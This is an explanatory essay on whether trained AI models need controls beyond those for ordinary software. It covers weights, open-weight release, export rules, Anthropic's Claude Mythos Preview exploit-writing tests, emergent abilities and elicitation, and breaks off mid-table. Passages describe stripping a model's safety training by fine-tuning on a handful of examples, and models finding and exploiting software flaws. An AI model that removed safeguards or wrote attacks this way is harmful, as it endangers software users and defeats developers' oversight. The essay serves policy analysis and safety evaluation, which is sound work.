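# Whether machine-learning models need different controls from ordinary software

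## What a trained model is and what the dispute is about

A machine-learning model is a computer program that uses a large file of numbers that a computer has calculated by processing examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do systems that recognise faces or translate text. Governments now write rules about who may receive models, what tests their makers must run and when makers may publish them. People disagree about what sort of rules these should be. Some argue that a trained model is a new kind of object, so limits on the file of numbers, or on access to it, are fundamentally different from limits on programs. Others argue that a model is advanced software, and that export law, security practice, liability and the rules on particular uses already cover it.

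### Code, weights and training

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, a list of instructions in a language that people can read. A computer's processor cannot follow source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into object code, a file of machine-readable instructions that people can hardly read. Operating systems and applications are usually object code, according to the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code*, a short note on terms in US export law.

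Programs also use numbers, and in a machine-learning model the numbers largely determine what the program does. They are called weights, or parameters. For example, a simple program might take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The weights here are w1, w2 and b (textbooks call b the bias and often list it separately). With the weights (1, 1, −1.5), an example from the university course chapter *Rosenblatt's Perceptron*, the program computes AND, which means it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the last weight is changed to −0.5, it computes OR and outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

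| x1 | x2 | Sum with (1, 1, −1.5) | Output (AND) | Sum with (1, 1, −0.5) | Output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The code is identical in both cases, so a person cannot tell from the code alone whether the program computes AND or OR. Someone who also has the weights can work it out by hand, because there are only three of them.

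In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed a rule by which a machine could find the weights from examples with known answers. This process is called training. Suppose the program starts with the AND weights and the trainer wants it to compute OR. The trainer shows it the input (1, 0), for which the right answer is 1. The program outputs 0, which is too low, so the rule adds each input to its own weight and adds 1 to b. The weights are now (2, 1, −0.5). They differ from the OR weights in the table, but they give the right answer for all four possible inputs. Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I of 1958, stored its adjustable weights in resistors that small electric motors turned during training.

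A language model has the same two parts on a different scale. Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method of training such models, described one for legislators in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He explained that the source code of Meta's Llama 3 has fewer than 300 non-blank lines, and that nearly all of its work is multiplying and adding lists of numbers. The larger version of the model that Meta released in April 2024 has about 70 billion weights, and the first three are 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0004.

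To run the model, the program turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, multiplies these by the weights, adds up the results, makes small adjustments such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats this many times. The final numbers indicate which word is likely to follow. Training starts from random weights. The program predicts the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and moves on to the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is the same process started from the weights of an existing model.

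The count of 300 lines is slightly low because it leaves out the standard libraries that carry out the multiplication, but such a program can be short even without them. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published MicroGPT, a file of about 200 lines that both trains and runs a small language model. Julio notes in *Demystifying AI* that the file imports only three of Python's basic modules. The model learns from 32,000 names and has 4,192 weights. According to the teaching page *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, it contains the same six components as a commercial language model. It differs from Llama 3 mostly in the number of weights and in the data and computation used to find them.

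### Weights as a form of software

One reply is that ordinary programs also take their behaviour from data files. A spelling checker depends on its word list, and a tax program depends on its table of rates. The Python interpreter is a fixed program that does whatever the file it is given specifies, whether that is a game or a payroll, and that file is plainly software. By the same reasoning, a model's weights would be software too.

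Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of software in a 2017 essay, "Software 2.0". *Wasted large language models* (Husom, Nylund and Prillard, 2026) describes his "Software 1.0" as code that people write and his "Software 2.0" as software in which the weights of a neural network encode the computer's instructions. In a later restatement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Karpathy says that developers specify an objective, such as accuracy at sorting images, and a search through possible programs finds a network that does well by that measure. On this view, the weights are the program, and the short file of code that runs them is closer to an interpreter.

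Both sides can use the essay, because it classes weights as software but also shows how they differ from older kinds. A programmer defined what each option in a settings file means. Object code is as hard to read as weights, but a compiler made it from source code that somebody wrote and can go back to. A file of weights has only the training program and the training data behind it, and neither describes what the model will do. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* gives Karpathy's later version of the contrast, which is that older software automates what people can specify and newer software automates what they can verify. A developer who can only verify a model knows about the tasks on which somebody has checked it, and is less sure of the rest.

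Legal definitions alone do not settle whether a model's weights are software. The US Export Administration Regulations cover exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, defines software as a collection of programs and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process". Husom and colleagues describe weights as low-level instructions, which would fit that definition. Howard describes them as a list of numbers that the code takes as input, which fits less well. The regulations also have a category called "technology" for information needed to develop, produce or use an item, including formulae and tables, and a lawyer could argue that weights belong in either category.

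### Who holds the weights

Much depends on who has a copy of a trained model's weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send inputs and receive outputs over the internet but never hold the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source software, because a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data or the training code.

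According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can customise the model in ways the developer never planned and remove its safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, which keeps their data private but also prevents the developer from seeing how they use it. The developer cannot take the weights back, because even if a website deletes the file, people who already have it can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

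A control on weights governs who may obtain the file, through security against theft, export licences or bans on publication. It need not affect a customer abroad who only sends questions to a hosted model. A control on access governs who may use the service and for what, through identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, or account closures. It works while only the provider runs the model, but does very little once the weights are public. The United States has tried both. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that a rule of January 2025 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, and that a letter of June 2026 required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person.

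A developer can also choose an option between hosting a model and publishing its weights, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing the model in stages. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model and so change its behaviour without having the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Hosting alone did not prevent this, but it let OpenAI inspect such requests and withdraw the service, which a developer who has published the weights cannot do.

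### Four claims for distinct controls

The case for giving models their own controls consists of four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

1. The code of a model does not reveal its capabilities, that is, the tasks it can perform to a stated standard under stated conditions.
2. The capabilities lie in the weights.
3. A copy of the weights transfers the capabilities, and nobody can recall a copy after its release.
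4. The existing rules for software therefore do not suffice.

The AND/OR program supports the claim about code for a toy case, and training supports it for large models. A language model runs on much the same code on the first day of training as on the last, but at the start its weights are random and it can do nothing useful. It is harder to say how much this distinguishes models from ordinary software. Programmers can overlook serious flaws for years, so source code does not reveal everything about an ordinary program either. But a reviewer can at least read the source code to learn what the author meant each part to do. A model with billions of weights has no such text, so the reviewer has to test it.

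*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that a model's capabilities lie in its weights. One network in the study translated simple commands into actions. It had learned to combine "walk", "look" and "run" with other words, but it had been trained on "jump" only on its own, and it translated none of the combined commands containing "jump" correctly. The researchers gave the grammar of the commands to Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote a short program that changed 257 of the network's weights and left its architecture and code as they were. The network then translated 99.8% of those commands exactly right, and its performance on the old commands did not change. Training a network on examples generated from the grammar reached 99.6%, but changed 152,718 weights.

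With the code held constant, the new ability can only have come from the changed numbers. The experiment is also a partial exception to the common remark that nobody writes a model's weights, because a program computed the new numbers on purpose and the reason they work is known. The edit moved the numbers that stand for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", so that the network could treat the new word like the familiar ones. When Li and colleagues copied fixed edits between image networks that they had trained separately, the gains were negligible, but running the editing programs afresh on each network kept 83 to 110% of the original gain on average. A capability therefore can't be transferred separately from the rest of the network, and a copy has to include the whole set of weights, which fit one another. The largest image network in the study had 11.7 million weights,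 several thousand times fewer than Llama 3's larger version, so such neat edits may not be possible there.

Some of what a model can do may also depend on things outside the file. *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) describes a "Software 3.0", in which prompts, feedback from tools and external memory shape a model's behaviour as it runs. If these add much capability, a control on weights covers only part of what the model can do.

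The claim about copying is the least controversial and the least specific to models, since published source code cannot be recalled either. But a copy of the weights contains the result of an unusual amount of work. According to Howard, more than 99% of the computation in training generally goes into the base model, the general-purpose version that developers then fine-tune. Anyone with the file gets the result of that computation without paying for it, and can modify the model at little cost. The Chinese model Qwen 2 72B answered that Taiwan had never been a country. Dolphin, a version fine-tuned in about 0.03% of the original training time, called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status. Most readers outside China will consider that an improvement, but the same method also removes a model's refusal to help with a crime.

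The last claim is about law, and it follows from the other three only if existing rules depend on somebody being able to read the code or recall the product. Its supporters often argue by analogy with other industries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a national register of the most advanced models, and compares it with the registers that already exist for drugs, chemicals, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to report its size, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), its test results and other details, and other businesses could use only registered models. The proposal is fairly mild, since it includes no licensing or mandatory safety standards. But the state would track the model itself, as it does a drug, and few programs have ever been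 tracked this way.

### The case that existing law is enough

Those who oppose distinct controls can accept nearly all the points about code, weights and copying, and still argue that a model is software and that harm comes from its use. The journalist Reed Albergotti has written that "AI is just software", and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has also stated that AI is software.

Howard argues that law should apply to the deployment of a model rather than its release, which is handing over the weights and code. Weights on a disk do nothing, and running the code on them only turns one list of numbers into another. Harm becomes possible at deployment, when somebody builds a system that feeds the model inputs and lets its outputs affect the world. Much existing law already applies to deployment, since using a model to steal or for illegal racial profiling breaks the same laws as using any other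 tool. The operator of a deployed system can also test it in its actual setting, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, none of which is possible with a bare model. A model's size is also a poor guide to danger. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly cut people's welfare payments, relied on a simple algorithm that no threshold for advanced AI would have covered. And a rule on release would restrict those who publish weights but not the large companies that only host their models.

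Gomes also objects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, users may turn to foreign providers or informal channels, where oversight is weaker.

The point that weights are inert is the weakest part of this case, since blueprints are inert too and the export regulations list them as technology. The argument about deployment is much stronger, because deployment involves an identifiable person who can be held responsible, but it works only if the law can reach that person. A hospital or bank that deploys a model will submit to testing, but a criminal group that runs downloaded weights on its own computers to write fraudulent messages, which is Howard's example, is already breaking the law and won't submit to it. Supporters of distinct controls therefore want to act earlier, while one known company still has the only copy of the weights.

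Acting earlier burdens every lawful user, and whether that burden is justified depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. To assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, NTIA compares them with hosted models, with other technology such as search engines, and with weights that are already public. It found that evidence on all three comparisons was hard to get because most research examines models after their release. Proof that a restriction was needed might therefore come only after the weights were public.

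## Claude Mythos Preview and abilities found by testing the finished model

In spring 2026, Anthropic's tests of its general-purpose language model Claude Mythos Preview showed that it could find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them far more often than the company's earlier models. Evidence about a model's risks usually arrives after release, but Anthropic had this evidence beforehand and kept the model off general sale. The case bears on the first claim for distinct controls, that people cannot tell a model's capabilities from its code, because Anthropic had the code and the weights but learned about the ability by testing.

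### What Anthropic measured

The tests covered the ability to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and the ability to write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to do something the system's owner has not allowed.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and reported either a flaw with steps to reproduce it or no flaw. Each copy of the model worked on a different file so that hundreds of copies would not report the same flaw, and a final copy checked whether each report was real and important.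 Human contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

The researchers looked for unknown flaws because a model may remember a known one from its training data, and because Mythos Preview had come close to the top score on most of their existing tests. It found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious. The oldest they had found by then was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on that system cost less than $20,000 in total. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix when Anthropic published the results, so it could describe only a few, and readers had to take most of the count on trust.

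The comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, are easier to interpret because both models did the same tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added two tests designed by university researchers, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. In both, the model receives a known flaw, since fixed, and has to write an exploit for it.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
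|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete control of a program, in about 7,000 runs on open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws, two hours each | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in the engine that Chrome uses | 0 | 21 |

These figures count successes in tests, not attacks on software as people use it. Anthropic had cautioned that Opus 4.6's Firefox exploits worked only because the test removed some of the browser's defences. The Mythos Preview figure comes from a repeat of that experiment, so the same caution probably applies. ExploitGym's main results also come from runs with some protections switched off.

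The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos and had fixed 22 after an earlier scan with Opus 4.6. But the two scans covered different versions of the browser, and the figures do not show how much effort went into each. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that much of the surge in reported flaws could reflect a surge in spending. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90%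 confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is the developer's own account, but it is plausible. Training still contributed indirectly, because Anthropic did train the model to be good at programming, and the skills needed to repair a flaw overlap with those needed to exploit it. The size of the gain was harder to foresee. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, a description that no longer fit the next model.

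### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and limited access to it the same day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it limited access because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and defenders needed time to repair their software first. It also said it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

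According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. That month, a US government order temporarily stopped access to the successor model, Mythos 5. In October Anthropic moved to three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

Project Glasswing controls access to a hosted model, and its terms depended on test results. A company that sells ordinary software also decides who may buy it, and Anthropic needed no new law to do the same. Opponents of distinct controls can therefore cite the project as evidence that existing arrangements work. The project's weakness is that it bound only one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to the same results within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed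 that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

### Ten runs of a simulated attack

The comparison with GPT-5.5 came from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten.

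One complete success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can do something. An attacker who can try again does not need a high success rate. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their counts over ten runs would still differ in about four comparisons out of five. Ten straight failures would also be weak evidence that a model can't do the task, since a model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

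The average number of steps completed uses more of the information from each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten runs. Epoch AI explains that the earlier results came from an internal version of the model and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had therefore looked at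 results for a version that the partners never used.

### The unexpected-capabilities argument

Three years earlier, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this sort of discovery called for its own kind of regulation. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and institutes, called the issue the "unexpected capabilities problem". Their argument has four steps.

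1. A model's overall error falls smoothly as its developer adds data, weights and training compute, but its performance on a particular task can improve suddenly.
2. A general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all.
3. Users and developers can add to its abilities after release, by fine-tuning the model, connecting it to tools or finding better prompts.
4. A rule that covers only known users in a few sensitive industries will therefore miss some of the dangers, and governments should require testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

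The group concluded that these models pose a problem "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software". It also based this conclusion on how hard it is to prevent misuse and how easily models spread. The conclusion was partly a forecast, because the group did not think any model then on the market had capabilities that could threaten public safety on the scale it had in mind.

Mythos Preview fits the argument fairly well. Anthropic did not aim for the ability, learned its extent by testing, and restricted access because of what it found. But the ability was of a known kind. Anderljung and colleagues had listed offensive cyber capabilities among their four examples, and the AI Security Institute had tracked them since 2023. People did not know how strong the ability would be or when it would arrive. A law requiring tests for a fixed list of dangers would have caught it. Such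 a law would work less well for abilities that nobody had thought to list, and Mythos Preview provides no evidence of how often those occur.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The first step of the argument rested largely on a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of short sums such as three-digit addition, but scores rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion weights.

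In another of their examples, experts guessed wrong about why a model failed. The task was to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion weights, beat chance.

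In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came instead from how researchers scored the tests. A test of addition usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers counted correct digits, scores rose gradually and predictably with model size.

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then its per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power.

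| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

Per-step accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the success rate rises by about 3 percentage points, then 8, then 24. Someone who measures only completed tasks will see almost no improvement for a long time, then what looks like a new ability. The institute's simulated attack shows a similar pattern. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose by about a third, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten.

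Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement, and found that a smoother measure, based on the probability a model gives to the right answer, improved while test scores stayed flat. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which the lack of partial credit does not explain well. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps remain even when researchers use continuous measures. In some cases, models that differ only in their random starting weights split into two groups, one that acquires the ability and one that does not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point, which suggests a real reorganisation inside those small models.

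Schaeffer and colleagues probably explain a large share of the early examples. Their result weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable, but it does less to weaken the overall case for distinct controls. Damage from a cyberattack usually depends on whether the whole attack works, so the measure that jumps is often the one that matters to a regulator. A smooth measure gives warning only if somebody has chosen the task, divided it into steps and tested a series of models on it. That warning still comes from testing, and neither side of the dispute claims to read abilities from code.

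### Forecasting an ability before the model is finished

If abilities grow smoothly on the right measure, a government could plan for them. The AI Security Institute has looked for such a trend in its cyber tests. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

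The forecasts got the direction right but underestimated the speed. The latest models are also hard to place on the curve, because the set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more and both models completed nearly all of them. The institute does not know whether the two results are a temporary departure from the trend or the start of a faster one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains that they do not reflect a sudden jump in capability. Epoch AI's estimate suggests a middle view, in which the model arrived seven months ahead of schedule but followed a path that people could already see.

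This method predicts roughly what the best models will do by a certain date, but not what a particular model will be able to do when its training ends. A developer can test saved versions during training, but the two versions of Mythos Preview show that such tests can underestimate the finished model. Anyone who relied on the earlier version's results would have concluded that the model could not complete the institute's second simulation. Results also depend on how much computation the model may use while it works and on the software around it.

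### Whether ordinary programs are just as opaque

One objection is that nobody can fully predict ordinary software either, and a theorem seems to support it. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints the word "yes". If we add a line that prints "yes" to the end of a program that prints nothing, the new program prints "yes" if and only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. A similar argument works for deleting files, sending data or any other behaviour.

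Rice's theorem does little to separate models from other software. If anything, it applies less directly to a model, because choosing one next word takes a fixed amount of arithmetic that always finishes, and the number of possible inputs of a given length is finite. Someone could in principle test them all, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces, there are 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 pieces, which is too many to test in practice. If a developer connects the model to tools and memory and lets it run without limit, the whole system is an ordinary program and the theorem applies in full.

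The theorem is also about arbitrary programs, which engineers do not write. They start from a specification of what the program should do, divide the work into modules that a reviewer can check one at a time, and write source code that other people can read. For some programs, they can even prove particular properties. Nobody has a comparable description of a large model's abilities.

Mythos Preview's discoveries show how far this reply holds. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD that careful readers of its public source code had missed for 27 years. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

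Still, these flaws differ from a model's unknown abilities. The reviewers of OpenBSD knew what its networking code was for but overlooked a rare combination of conditions. Once the flaw was found, Carlini and colleagues could explain it in a few paragraphs, and the maintainers could repair it. By contrast, nobody can identify the weights that enable Mythos Preview to find such flaws, or remove those weights without harming its programming skill.

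The Python interpreter is a better comparison, since it can also do countless things its developers never listed. But whoever writes the program it runs has to supply the skill. Mythos Preview supplied the skill itself when engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take control of a system remotely. By the next morning they had a complete, working exploit.

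### Reading abilities from the weights

The first claim would matter much less if people could read a model's abilities from its weights. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the numbers inside a network produce its behaviour. One approach, which drew wide attention in November 2026, is to give the weights to another language model and ask it what they do. The attention began with a blog post by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, who found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could interpret and modify a network from a plain list of its numbers. Willison (2026) described the post in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* and repeated one of its examples on a laptop with a much smaller model.

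*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that, in such readings, a language model could name the game a small network had learned to play, the shape an image generator drew and the language a tiny text model had been trained on. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), but it could when it also saw which words each model attended to as it processed text. These attention patterns exist only while a model is running, so this success depended on a kind of test.

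The same study included readings in which the language model could not run the network or any other code. It concluded that the model had answered from simple local arithmetic and prior expectations, without tracing how the weights work together. The study also warns against treating successful edits as proof of understanding. In one widely reported case, changes to 131,072 of a small Qwen model's 0.8 billion weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An editor can find such changes by trying many and keeping those that work. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists, among other reactions, an article that calls the reporting of this result misleading.

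*WeightBench* (2026), a test designed to exclude that sort of trial and error, found that language models could write small working control networks from a description alone. They could not reliably repair or compress large language models without damaging other abilities, and the study describes the skill as in its "infant phase". To make their edits with *WeightCode*, Li and colleagues had to know in advance which ability to look for. A regulator examining a model like Mythos Preview would start without that knowledge, so for now inspecting the weights cannot replace testing the finished model.

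## Experiments that change what the same model can do

Two people with identical copies of a model's weights can get very different test results if one writes a better prompt, allows more running time or connects the model to a search engine. Getting a model to show the best performance it can reach is called elicitation. Most elicitation methods leave the weights unchanged, which complicates the second claim for distinct controls, that capabilities lie in the weights.

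### How the same weights give better results

The simplest method is to write a better prompt. A language model continues the text it receives, so a few solved examples at the start make the right kind of answer more likely.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model asked for only the answer to 17 × 24 has to get it right in one or two tokens. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them to reach 408.

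A scaffold, often called a harness, is ordinary software around the model that can give it tools. When the model's output contains a request for a web search, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model's output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. The scaffold can also start the same task many times. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and the scaffold can keep one that passes a check.

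Small changes to a scaffold can greatly affect a model's performance. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, questions that required two searches. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and never found the text about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. A revised scaffold searched for the name from the first step. It found the text in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

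### Converting improvements into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure such methods on a common scale. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz, so the paper expresses each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. It calls this the compute-equivalent gain and defines it in four steps.

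1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its score again with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. On a set of school mathematics problems, prompting the smaller version to reason step by step raised its score by more than switching to the larger version did. The gain from prompting was therefore equivalent to multiplying the training compute by at least about nine.

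Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The full range of gains was wider. Many of the methods included some further training.

| Method | Weights | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Unchanged | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
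| Step-by-step reasoning | Unchanged | Over 9 on several tests | None | About 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Unchanged | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Second model added | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to use a web browser | Changed | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | No increase |
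| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Changed | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | About 0.1% | No increase |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Changed | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | No increase |
| Training to follow instructions | Changed | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | No increase |

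Only the first three methods in the table show that performance can improve without changing any weights. They have no upfront cost but make each use of the model more expensive, whereas further training usually does the reverse.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who invent a method tend to publish the tests on which it does well. The larger PaLM had also received too little training for its size, which made it easier to match and inflated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models showed smaller gains. For many scaffolds the group could not calculate a figure, because a model that can only produce text cannot do the task at any size. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024, so asking them to probably helps less now.

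### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A person who makes one attempt will probably conclude that the model can't do the task, even though 50 attempts with the same weights would probably lead them to conclude that it can.

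Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Fifty attempts would produce two or three right answers on average and more than 47 wrong ones. An attacker knows when an exploit works, and a programmer can run tests, but a medical opinion or a business plan is harder to check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit many answers to the same question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, resubmission added 25 percentage points to their scores. Without that feedback it added 9, and even this is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right.

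The attempts must also be independent, and an average success rate over many tasks can hide that they are not. If a model always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95, it will have solved 5% of them after one attempt at each and still 5% after fifty. In one test that Kim and colleagues used, a model had to work out the starting materials of chemical reactions. Even with an improved scaffold and 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, it never solved 68 of them.

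When both conditions roughly hold, the effect can be very large. AlphaCode, a 2022 system from Google DeepMind, wrote many candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed example tests, and submitted ten of the rest. According to Davidson and colleagues, a version with 300 million weights that wrote a million candidates did better than a version with 9 billion weights that wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

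### Recent measurements

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models in the same simple scaffold with far more tokens than published tests usually allow, and averaged the gains across the models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
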